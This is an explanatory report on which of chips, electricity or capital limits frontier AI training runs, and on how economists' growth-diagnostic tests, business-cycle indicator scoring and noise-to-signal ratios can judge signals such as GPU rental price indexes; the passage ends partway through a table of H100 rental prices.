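# Leading indicators of whether chips, power or capital limits AI training

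## What limits a frontier training run and what "binding" means

A frontier training run produces a new AI model using about as much computing power as the largest training runs of its time. It needs AI chips, electricity to run them and capital to pay for both, all at the same time. Whichever of these is scarcest limits the size of the run, and economists call it the binding constraint. AI companies seldom disclose which input limits their largest runs, so investors, power companies and governments try to infer it from figures they can see, such as the hourly rent of a chip, the queue for grid connections or the interest rate on data center debt. A leading indicator is a figure like these that moves before the change it signals and appears early enough for someone to act on it.

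The inputs have grown quickly. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a cluster that needed about 27 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that by November 2026 the largest AI data center, an Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses, could supply about 1,037 MW to its computing hardware. One training run may not use the whole site, so the largest runs have probably grown by less than the difference between these two figures.

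### From money to a training run

A training run first needs financing, and the company that trains the model often doesn't buy the hardware. Cloud companies own nearly all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The developer rents capacity under contract, and the cloud company uses its own profits or borrowed money to buy the chips and secure the buildings. Google and Meta mostly own what they use. Spending on AI chips and data centers will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and it already takes up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies.

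The physical orders come next. Estimates in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* show that how long an order takes depends mainly on how much the buyer wants.

| Step | Scale of investment | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent existing chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| Build a data center | about $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
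| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Expand an existing chip factory | about $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | about $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

These steps overlap, so the total wait is shorter than the sum of their times. A buyer can order chips while builders are still working on the shell, and the slowest step determines the completion date. By the same estimates, each tenfold increase in a company's stock of computing power adds about a year to the wait. New chip factories and the lithography machines inside them matter over a longer period than the one in which a company plans a single run.

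Once a building has its roof, workers still have to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. Epoch AI allows 150 days for this by default, and longer where cooling or power equipment is late. Training then takes months. Llama 3.1 405B took 72 days, and Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, found that many runs now exceed 100 days. Developers avoid much longer runs because training methods improve so fast that a model begun a year ago would be trained with outdated ones.

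Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a data center's first gigawatt. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, is at the fast end of that range. Land clearing began next to an existing building in February 2025, according to the timeline in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), which analysts pieced together from satellite and drone images and company filings. By October, a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia processors was running on 239 MW. By mid-June 2026, the site had roughly 440,000 processors, 946 MW for computing hardware and a capital cost of $35.8 billion. The existing building probably sped up the project, as did the gas turbines that the company installed just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

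Because of these delays, the chips and power available to a run in late 2026 depend largely on decisions made in 2024 and 2025. A shortage can outlast the conditions that caused it, and money raised today mostly helps with shortages a year or more away.

### What a gigawatt costs and holds

Companies and analysts use gigawatts (GW) to describe two different measures of a data center's power. IT power is what the computing hardware can draw. Facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses, and is usually 1.2 to 1.4 times as large. In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware. It estimated the total capital cost per gigawatt of facility power at about $30 billion.

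Cost estimates for newer chips have varied widely. 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* reported a June 2026 calculation by the research firm Bernstein for Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation. A gigawatt of total site power would hold 3,557 racks of 72 processors each, about 256,000 processors in all, and cost about $47 billion. The racks accounted for $32 billion, and land, buildings, and electrical and mechanical equipment for $15 billion. Bernstein had assumed a steep rise in memory prices. By October its range was $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion per gigawatt, with Vera Rubin still the most expensive option, according to 东方财富网's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a figure of $50 billion to $60 billion in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*. On these estimates, $100 billion announced for data centers could pay for anywhere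 from under two gigawatts to nearly three.

The number of chips a gigawatt can power also depends on the chip generation. Colossus 2 has about 465,000 processors per gigawatt of IT power, all from Nvidia's older Blackwell generation. Each draws a little over 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, compared with about 3 kilowatts for a Rubin processor on Bernstein's figures.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of running a data center. Epoch AI modelled the yearly cost of one with 1 GW of IT power at $8.5 billion, with the purchase of servers and buildings spread over their working lives. The model's inputs (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, hardware in use 71 percent of the time) imply an electricity bill of about $0.6 billion, or 7 percent of the total. The assumed life of the hardware has a much larger effect, and with three-year servers the yearly cost rises to about $13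 billion. A developer can therefore absorb a large rise in electricity prices much more easily than a two-year delay in getting a power connection.

### Binding constraints and shadow prices

The following example is illustrative. A developer plans a run for next year. Chip makers can deliver 400,000 chips, the power supply can run 500,000, and the developer's funding covers 560,000, including the share of the building and electricity that each chip needs. A working chip requires all three inputs, so the largest possible run N is the smallest of the three numbers:

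N = min(C, P, K)

where C stands for chips, P for power and K for capital, each counted in chips' worth. Chips bind, and the run uses 400,000. Deliveries then rise to 600,000, and later lenders cut the developer's funding to 440,000 chips' worth.

| Stage | Chips | Power | Capital | Largest run | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 400,000 | 500,000 | 560,000 | 400,000 | chips |
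| Deliveries rise | 600,000 | 500,000 | 560,000 | 500,000 | power |
| Lenders cut funding | 600,000 | 500,000 | 440,000 | 440,000 | capital |

The shadow price of an input is the gain from one more unit of it. At the start, one more chip enlarges the run by one chip, so the shadow price of chips, ∂N/∂C, is 1. One more unit of power or capital adds nothing, so their shadow prices are zero. An input with some left over always has a shadow price of zero, a rule called complementary slackness.

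A shadow price holds only for small changes. In the example, deliveries rise by 200,000 chips, but the run grows by only 100,000 because power becomes the limit at 500,000, leaving the other 100,000 chips without power. When lenders cut funding, the run shrinks by 60,000 chips although the supply of chips and power has not changed, so an observer who followed only those two markets would have missed the change.

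The binding constraint can also differ from the input that grows most slowly, because whether an input binds now depends on how much of it is left over. A Stanford web page on AI computing supply lists energy as the current bottleneck, with growth of 15 percent a year against 45 percent for chip production. If those rates persisted, energy would eventually bind, but they don't show that it binds now. In the first stage of the example, chips would still be the limit even if power stopped growing altogether.

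Market prices and shadow prices can also differ widely. A company may have finished buildings and installed servers but too little electricity to run them. In Epoch AI's cost model, one more megawatt would cost about $0.6 million a year in electricity and put to use equipment that costs nearly $8 million a year. The company would pay several times the normal tariff for that megawatt, yet the regulated price might not change. This gap is one reason observers look at waiting times and private power deals as well as tariffs.

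### Ties, substitutes and spare capacity

Two inputs can bind at nearly the same point. Suppose a company has 500,000 chips and power for exactly that many. Adding only chips or only power would not allow a larger run, but losing either would shrink it. If the company had power for 505,000 chips, chips would be the binding input, but a policy that increased chip supply could add only 5,000 chips to the run before power became the limit. Near-ties like this are probably common, because companies plan their purchases together and have little reason to pay for chips that arrive a year before the electricity.

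The formula also assumes that no input can substitute for another, which is false over a year or two. A developer short of power can spend more on efficient chips. In July 2026, Nvidia advertised that its Vera Rubin racks process about ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per megawatt as the previous generation (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). That is the seller's own figure, and it applies to finished models answering requests rather than to training. For raw 8-bit arithmetic, the Bernstein figures in 卜's article show a 3.5-fold gain per rack, so the benefit to a training run is probably well below tenfold. Chinese developers have made the opposite trade. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performs nearly twice as many operations per second as a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips but uses much more power, according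 to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*.

A longer training run can also substitute for more power. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI considered a run with 5,000 times the computation of Llama 3.1 405B. It expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and the run to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24 (4 × 2 × 3), so the run would need only about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 GW. When such trades are possible, several inputs can have positive shadow prices at once, and it makes more sense to ask which shortage costs the most than to look for a single limit.

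Capital differs from the other two inputs because it pays for them. A shortage of chips or memory raises their price, so the same budget buys less. If the cost of an installed chip rose by 20 percent in the second stage of the example, funding for 560,000 chips would cover only about 467,000. Capital would then replace power as the binding constraint, even though lenders had not withdrawn any funding.

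Sometimes no input binds. A developer with access to 400,000 chips may train on 350,000 because it doubts that customers would pay for a larger model, or because it judges a larger model unsafe. More chips, power or money would not change the run, so all three shadow prices are zero. Weak demand can look like a shortage of capital because both reduce spending, but only a developer short of capital would use more funding if it were offered on the same terms. Regulation could also hold a run below the available inputs. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists regulation and a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend.

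### Training and inference

Training produces a model, and inference runs the finished model each time a person or program sends it a request. Training, inference and the experiments that researchers run between large training runs all compete for the same chips, buildings and electricity. When Epoch AI and EPRI reviewed AI power demand, each of the three accounted for about a third of it. Based on press reports, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing at $4.1 billion for training and research and about $2.7 billion for inference.

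Most market signals reflect the sum of these demands. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a May 2026 estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the world's capacity to serve tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grew about tenfold. Such a surge in demand can raise chip rents and fill data centers even if no developer enlarges a training run that year. A developer can also train a larger model during a shortage by diverting chips from serving its customers.

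World supply is a loose guide to what any one run can use. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that a single frontier run used about 2.5 percent of installed AI computing capacity while it was in progress. Epoch AI also found that the five best-supplied developers together probably had less than half of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. Frontier runs can therefore grow faster than global chip production for some years, as long as their developers can rent a larger share of that capacity.

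Frontier runs also use clusters that the developer owns or holds under long contracts, while much of the public price data comes from shorter rentals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The hourly price of a few dozen chips is at best a rough guide to the price of such a deal. But Anthropic also buys computing on the short-term market. It blamed a lower margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, according to the research company Sacra. Its total spending on computing and infrastructure that quarter was nearly $10 billion, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. These totals don't show how much of the short-term capacity went to training.

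### Estimates of the limits to 2030

The best-known attempt to rank the constraints is a 2024 study by Epoch AI, which estimated how large a training run each input would allow by 2030. It measured size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
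|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits how fast training can run. Training steps must run one after another, each step takes some minimum time, and beyond a certain point developers gain little by putting more data into each step.

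The power estimate for several sites depends on many assumptions. US data center capacity would grow by 15 percent a year, from about 40 GW to 90 GW, and uses other than AI would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest company might hold a third of that and devote 80 percent of its share to one run, which comes to about 8 GW. Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4, would likely be feasible by 2030, and that power would probably bind first and chips second. The ranges in the table overlap so widely that this order is a judgement about likely values. The order also leaves out capital. Epoch AI noted that developers would have to be willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, but it did not analyze that decision thoroughly.

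Epoch AI's work in 2025 gave more weight to capital. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, again found that growth could continue, reaching models trained with 1,000 times the computation of the largest in 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion. The study with EPRI forecast demand of 4 to 16 GW for the largest runs of 2030, but Epoch AI warned that the grid might not be able to supply that much. The essay on lead times was less optimistic. It argued that investors would want to see returns from one round of building before paying for the next, and that the rounds were getting longer. If OpenAI's computing power kept growing on trend, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI estimated that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

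By 2026 the main concern was the gap between the leading developers and the rest of the industry. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing power of newly sold chips grew about 2.5-fold. Epoch AI also calculated that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. The leaders can grow faster than the total supply only until they hold most of it. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers that start with a fifth of the world's AI computing and grow a third faster than the total would hold about 80 percent of it within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion, which Epoch AI thought feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. On this account,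 the leading developers can postpone the limit for a few years by taking a larger share of supply, after which capital and chip production bind at the same time.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose advisory panel was nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, reached a similar conclusion about the physical inputs. It found that exponential growth in computing is "technically feasible" until around 2030, without fundamental bottlenecks in chip manufacturing or energy production. The two findings are not fully independent, because the report uses Epoch AI's data on training computation and an Epoch AI researcher belonged to the writing group. The report is more cautious about capital. Frontier runs already cost about $500 million in computing, the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion, and companies may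 cut their investment sharply if revenue disappoints. The report also lists as an evidence gap whether energy production, chip manufacturing and capital spending can keep pace with AI development.

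## How to judge a signal

A rise in turbine prices is a useful signal about AI training only if power limits the largest runs and the price data appear before the shortage is obvious. Economists have worked on both problems in other fields. Studies of slow growth in poor countries produced tests of whether a particular constraint is the one holding growth back, and research on recessions and currency crises produced ways to score warning signals.

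### Four tests of a binding constraint

Governments can rarely fix everything that holds back growth, so *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) proposes starting with the constraint whose removal would help most. The method ranks obstacles by the direct gain from easing each one slightly, a form of shadow price. The largest obstacle may not rank first. A country that taxes foreign borrowing heavily may gain almost nothing from ending the tax if its businesses have few projects worth borrowing for. Similarly, the equipment with the longest delivery time need not limit AI training, because companies may have ordered enough of it years ago.

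*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) explains how to apply growth diagnostics, and *Diagnostics for Industrialisation* (Lippolis, 2022) summarises the method's four tests. An input probably limits output if its shadow price is high, changes in its supply change output, people try to get around the shortage, and those who need little of the input do better than those who need a lot.

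Brazil and El Salvador show why price matters more than quantity. Both countries saved and invested little in the 1990s, but Hausmann and colleagues concluded that a shortage of savings limited growth only in Brazil. In 1998 Brazil was paying about 12 percentage points more than safe borrowers on its foreign bonds, and its overnight interest rate exceeded 30 percent after inflation. El Salvador had some of the lowest interest rates in the region, and its banks had more money than local borrowers wanted.

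In 2026, Anthropic accepted a lower margin to buy extra short-term computing, so the shadow price it put on computing was evidently high. However, the rent on a working chip also pays for its building and electricity, so the purchase doesn't show whether chips, buildings or electricity were scarce.

Some prices don't reflect scarcity at all. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, warn that subsidised electricity tariffs, power cuts, interest rate ceilings and credit rationing all make the observed price of an input differ from its real cost to a business. For example, a company may wait years to connect a data center to the grid while the electricity tariff stays flat.

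The second test is what happens when supply changes. Brazil's economy grew when foreign money was plentiful and slowed when it was scarce. Emigrants sent a surge of money to El Salvador, but domestic saving fell by almost as much and total investment did not rise. Chips and power at Colossus 2 both roughly quadrupled between October 2025 and June 2026, so the site's growth doesn't show which input had been limiting it. A better test would be a finished building that gets its grid connection early. If the operator fills it with chips at once, power was probably the limit.

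Colossus 2 is also an example of a company getting around a shortage. Its gas turbines in Mississippi are evidence that the local grid could not have supplied the site in time. That evidence is suggestive at best, because companies also install turbines for reliability or as insurance.

Hahn's *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth* quotes Hausmann's illustration of the fourth test. Camels thrive in the Sahara but hippopotamuses do not, which suggests that water limits animal life there. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 needs a lot of electricity, as a hippopotamus needs a lot of water, so its use by Chinese developers suggests that electricity is not their scarcest input. But US export controls restrict which Nvidia chips these developers can buy instead, so they might use Huawei's system even if electricity were fairly scarce.

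Because each test can mislead, the Mindbook's approach is to combine them using Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of new evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40 percent chance that power binds. The analyst expects to see companies installing their own turbines with 80 percent probability if power binds and 50 percent if it does not. The turbines then appear, and the new probability is:

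(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.52

The evidence raises the probability only from 40 to 52 percent, because turbines would have been fairly likely anyway. Dixit (2007), in *Evaluating Recipes for Development Success*, also proposed a Bayesian procedure. According to Lippolis, Dixit wanted researchers to establish how often each cause produces each symptom. No one has these frequencies for AI training, so the probabilities an analyst uses are mostly judgement.

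### Criticisms of the method

The most practical complaint about the tests is that they find too many constraints. In *Constraints to growth*, an opinion piece about development banks' use of the method, Mercer-Blackman argues that it seldom yields priorities because almost any problem can look like a major constraint in some context. Someone who looks only for signs of a shortage of power, chips or credit in AI will find them. Santos and Hani make a related point that skills limit a business only when they are scarcer than the other inputs it needs. An analyst therefore has to test chips, power and capital before naming any one of them as the constraint.

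Lippolis reviews several other objections. Rodriguez asked why a government should remove one constraint completely when it could halve two, and the method's own creators have often recommended tackling several at once. This matters for AI because near-ties between inputs are probably common. Aghion and Durlauf noted that the method cannot handle a factor that lacks both supply and demand. A developer with little funding and few customers for a larger model might not offer lenders a high interest rate, so capital would look plentiful. Neither more funding alone nor more customers alone would lead to a larger run.

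Felipe and Usui (2008), in *Rethinking the Growth Diagnostics Approach*, warn that using growth diagnostics indiscriminately can lead to misguided conclusions. They object to the assumption that more investment is always the way to grow, since a country can also use its existing investment better. Similarly, a better training method can produce a more capable model without a larger run. The tests can therefore show what limits the size of a run, but not everything that limits progress.

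Interviews with successful companies are especially doubtful evidence. The economist Dani Rodrik took the camel story as a reason to distrust them, since the companies that survive a shortage may be those it hurts least. Hahn replied that a camel in a desert would still worry about water, and suggested separating the constraints on existing firms from those that keep new firms out. A hyperscaler with ample cash may rightly complain about power, while a would-be competitor may be limited by capital because it can't get a loan to start building.

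The tests also describe the present better than the future. The Dominican Republic grew quickly for more than a decade after modest reforms, until a banking crisis interrupted its growth in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues interpret the crash as a sign that growth raises the shadow prices of other constraints, such as weak institutions, until one of them binds. Similarly, in AI, a power shortage can follow when a chip shortage eases. The tests don't show when such a change will happen, so forecasters need a different tool for that.

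### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

In *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators* (1967), Moore and Shiskin compared the dates when economic figures turned up or down with the dates of US recessions and recoveries. They called an indicator leading if its median turn came at least two months before the economy's, and lagging if it came at least two months after. They called it roughly coincident if it usually turned within three months of the economy, before or after. For all three labels, the pattern also had to recur often enough that chance was an unlikely explanation.

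Chip orders should lead growth in computing capacity, while electricity use at data centers should roughly coincide with it. Depreciation in company accounts should lag, because companies start charging it once the equipment is in service. A lagging figure is still useful for confirming a doubtful earlier signal.

Moore and Shiskin scored more than a hundred indicators from 0 to 100 on six criteria. Their worked example was new orders for durable goods, such as machinery and cars.

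| Criterion | Weight | What the score measures | New orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic significance | 20% | role in the business cycle and breadth of coverage | 75 |
| Statistical adequacy | 20% | quality of data collection and length of record | 72 |
| Conformity | 20% | how faithfully the figure rose and fell with past cycles | 88 |
| Timing | 20% | consistency of its leads or lags | 84 |
| Currency | 10% | how promptly the figure appears | 80 |
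| Smoothness | 10% | how rarely it changes direction by chance | 60 |

New orders had a weighted average score of 78, among the highest of all the indicators. They turned down a median of eight months before the economy did, but with a standard deviation of about ten months, so they were a poor guide to the date of a recession. Across all the indicators, timing had the lowest average score of the six criteria.

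AI signals will probably score worst on statistical adequacy. Moore and Shiskin gave full marks to data reported directly by the businesses concerned, preferably all of them or a random sample. Many AI figures are analysts' estimates or whatever sellers choose to announce. The record is also short. An earlier list of criteria that Moore and Shiskin built on called for half a century of data, but the boom in AI chips dates mostly from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

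The weights are a matter of judgement, as Moore and Shiskin acknowledged. A scoring system is useful because it lets other people see and dispute those judgements.

### Lead time and publication delay

An event can precede a shortage by months and still give little warning, because someone has to collect and publish figures on it first. If the figures are erratic, the warning comes even later, since an analyst must average several months of data to see the trend.

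usable lead = lead of the event − publication delay − smoothing delay

Moore and Shiskin calculated how much warning the accession rate, the rate at which US manufacturers take on workers, gave in practice. It turned a median of four months before the number of nonfarm job placements and led it at eight of nine turning points. But the rate was so erratic that it needed a three-month average, which delayed the signal by one month, and publication delayed it by another. These delays reduced the usable lead to two months, and with them included, the rate led at only five of the nine turns and lagged at two.

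Suppose chip deliveries fall in July, suppliers report the fall in late October, and AI developers run short of chips in January. Deliveries fall six months before the shortage, but people who rely on the suppliers' reports get less than three months' warning. Anyone who waits for the next quarterly report to confirm the trend gets no warning. Tests on old data can hide this problem because they often use revised figures that forecasters did not have at the time.

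How much warning a signal must give depends on what the user can do in response. Three months may be enough to rent existing chips or postpone a training run, but not to build a data center.

### False alarms and missed shifts

A forecaster also has to decide how large a movement counts as a warning. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998) gave each indicator a threshold and treated any value beyond it as a signal that a crisis might follow within 24 months. A low threshold catches more crises but raises more false alarms, so they set the thresholds to balance the risk of missing a crisis against the risk of a false alarm.

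The noise-to-signal ratio measures how well an indicator does this. It is the share of quiet months with a signal (false alarms) divided by the share of pre-crisis months with a signal (correct alarms). The illustrative record below covers five years of a chip price index, during which the binding constraint changed twice. A signal counts as correct if a change followed within 12 months.

| | Shift within 12 months | No shift within 12 months |
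|---|---|---|
| Months with a signal | 18 | 9 |
| Months without a signal | 6 | 27 |
| Total | 24 | 36 |

The indicator signaled in 9 of the 36 months that were not followed by a shift within a year (25 percent) and in 18 of the 24 that were (75 percent). Its noise-to-signal ratio is 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33. A shift followed within a year in 40 percent of all months, but in 67 percent of months with a signal (18 of 27). An indicator with a ratio of 1 would be worthless, because it would signal as often in months without a shift ahead as in months with one. The turbine indicator in the earlier example has a ratio of 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, which is why it changed the analyst's mind so little.

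The threshold with the lowest ratio isn't always the best choice. With a much higher threshold, the index might signal in only three of the 24 pre-shift months and in none of the quiet ones. Its ratio would be zero, but it would miss 21 of the months when a warning was due. A policymaker who fears a missed shortage more than a false alarm would prefer a lower threshold and accept a higher ratio.

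Even for currency crises, where researchers can pool data from many countries, the approach has had mixed results. In *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, Edison extended the system and found that it anticipated some of the 1997 and 1998 crises fairly well but had several weaknesses.

### Too few past shifts

There is far less evidence for AI. The 60 months in the example contain only two shifts, and the months before each shift are not independent. A single additional shift, coming after 12 months without a signal, would lower the share of correct alarms from 75 to 50 percent and raise the ratio from 0.33 to 0.5.

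An indicator can also have an impressive record by chance. One that signals at random half the time has a one in four chance of signaling before both shifts. Someone who tests ten independent indicators of this kind has a 94 percent chance of finding at least one that signaled before both.

Moore and Shiskin faced a mild form of this problem. Unemployment among married men had led business peaks by an average of 15 months, but that average came from only two peaks, with leads of 19 and 11 months. Longer records of related series suggested that the typical lead was closer to four months.

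AI analysts have few long records to consult, and they lack an agreed list of dates for when the limit on training shifted, like the one economists have for US business cycles back to 1854. Two analysts could therefore disagree about whether a shift happened, and so about whether a signal was a false alarm. With so little history, a plausible mechanism deserves more weight than a good track record. A chip order has a clear physical link to a later cluster, so it is more credible than a share price that happened to fall before two shortages.

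### When money or rules attach to a measure

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Later writers have applied this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to any measure that becomes a target. People change their behavior to improve the figure, so it stops tracking what it used to measure.

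Grid connection queues can overstate demand, since a developer that wants an early place may file several requests for one data center. Loan terms could also distort a signal. If a lender required a neocloud to keep 80 percent of its chips rented, the company might offer deep discounts or rent chips to an affiliate. The share of chips rented would then stay high as demand weakened, and lenders would get no warning from it.

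A signal can also look inaccurate because people act on it. If a warning about a shortage of electrical transformers leads companies to order early and factories to expand, the shortage may never happen, and the warning will look like a false alarm even though it worked.

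## GPU rental prices

Publishers update rental prices for AI chips daily or even hourly, while most figures on AI hardware appear weeks or months after the events they describe. Cloud companies quote these prices in dollars per GPU-hour, the use of one chip for one hour, and index publishers combine the quotes into a single figure for each model of chip. The most closely watched models are two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer, Blackwell-generation B200. Rising rental prices are good evidence that demand for computing has grown faster than supply, but much weaker evidence about whether chips, power or capital is limiting supply. The indexes' prices have also differed at times by a third or more.

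### How publishers build an index

The type of rental matters most. On-demand customers pay by the hour and can leave at any time. Interruptible customers accept that the provider may take the chips back, usually in return for a discount. Fixed-term customers reserve chips for anything from a month to five years. (Cloud companies call interruptible rentals "spot" instances, while traders use "spot price" for any price paid now rather than later.)

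Frontier developers mostly sign long contracts. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that AI labs dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts. These often cover 50 MW or more, enough for about 24,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Smaller developers tend to rent for one to three years. One-year contracts also serve excess demand from large buyers, so SemiAnalysis considers their price the most sensitive sign of a tightening market. On-demand capacity is often what is left over from longer contracts.

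Publishers also choose whether to track posted prices or completed deals. Posted prices are easy to collect from providers' websites, but customers may negotiate a lower price or find nothing available. On-demand providers typically keep a price fixed for months and then change it abruptly, often after contract prices have moved. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared the two for mid-October 2026. An index of completed H100 rentals from neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, stood at $2.74 an hour. The median of 36 advertised on-demand rates was $3.53, or 29 percent higher. The two samples covered different providers and dates, so not all of that gap is a discount from the posted price.

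Posted prices can also hide differences between chips. In spring 2026, neoclouds listed the B200 and its successor, the B300, at prices within a few percent of each other. Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* found that the two chips' prices were not this close in larger, privately negotiated deals.

Hyperscalers charge much more than neoclouds, so including them raises an index. The consultancy IntuitionLabs found in September 2026 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft charged $6.88 to $14.24 per GPU-hour on demand, while neoclouds and online marketplaces charged $1.99 to $6.79. Suppose neoclouds charge $4 per GPU-hour and hyperscalers charge $10. From these same prices, an index would be $4.00 if it covered only neoclouds, $5.80 if it gave hyperscalers a 30 percent weight, and $7.00 if it gave them half the weight.

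The main publishers measure rental prices differently. Ornn, a start-up, uses only completed transactions, according to Chowdhry's *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (2026). Silicon Data, a pricing company, publishes daily indexes and, for the H100, separates neoclouds from hyperscalers. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month about one-year H100 contracts. It also publishes an hourly composite, which its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes as a weighted mean of prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces, with the most weight on hyperscalers. For the H100, the composite also includes survey data on contracts.

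The composite index has several safeguards against bad data. Each provider contributes at most one price an hour, a provider that joins or leaves the panel should not move the index by itself, and a cap rejects implausible jumps. When a source stops reporting prices, the index keeps using that source's last price for a limited time. These rules make the index smoother but could delay its response to a real shock.

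Some publishers have a commercial interest in the market they measure. The trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data, according to CME Group's (2026) announcement of futures based on Silicon Data's indexes. SemiAnalysis helps AI labs find chips to rent and arranges some of the deals it uses to check its survey. This work gives it access to prices few others can see, but also a stake in how the market develops.

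### Two chips, many prices

Measured rental prices depend heavily on the method used. The table shows four measures for the H100 in December 2025. The Silicon Data figure comes from Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, and the other three come from SemiAnalysis. The two ranges cover the middle half of prices.

| Measure | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| One-year contracts | 1.45 to 2.00 |
| Silicon Data index, December 9 | 2.00 |
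| On-demand rentals | 2.20 to 3.00 |
| Hourly composite | 2.81 |

The composite was 40 percent above Silicon Data's index. Its heavy weighting of hyperscalers probably explains much of that.

The gap between the B200 figures for April 2026 is harder to explain. SemiAnalysis put its composite at $3.68, while Ornn's index reached $4.95 late in the month, according to the investor Tunguz. Ornn's figure was a third higher even though the composite includes expensive hyperscalers, which should have raised it. Timing may account for the difference. Ornn's index had more than doubled in six weeks, from $2.31 in early March, and an index that relies on slow-moving posted prices and caps jumps would take longer to reflect such a rise. Neither figure shows what a desperate customer paid. SemiAnalysis reported that spring that customers were competing to pay $14 for interruptible B200s at Amazon.

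With gaps this large, changes within one index are more informative than differences between two. Someone who compared Silicon Data's H100 figure for one month with the SemiAnalysis composite for the next would wrongly conclude that prices had risen sharply. No publisher is yet the accepted authority. CF Benchmarks (2026) introduced its own H100 index in July because, it said, no transparent reference price was "widely established".

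### From the 2023 shortage to the rise of 2026

The H100 has the longest useful price record. During the 2023 shortage, its purchase price rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000, according to *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a study of possible futures contracts. Rents were also high. The table gives SemiAnalysis's history of H100 rents in dollars per GPU-hour.

| Period | Composite | On-demand | One-year contract |
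|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | no figure | 2.65 to 3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20 to 2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85 to 3.15 | 1.90 to 2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50 to 3.00 | 1.80 to 2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20 to 3.00 | 1.45 to 1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20 to 3.00 | 1.50 to 2.05 |
| February 2026 | 2.83 | sold out | 1.80 to 2.35 |
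| March 2026 | 2.80 | sold out | 2.00 to 2.70 |

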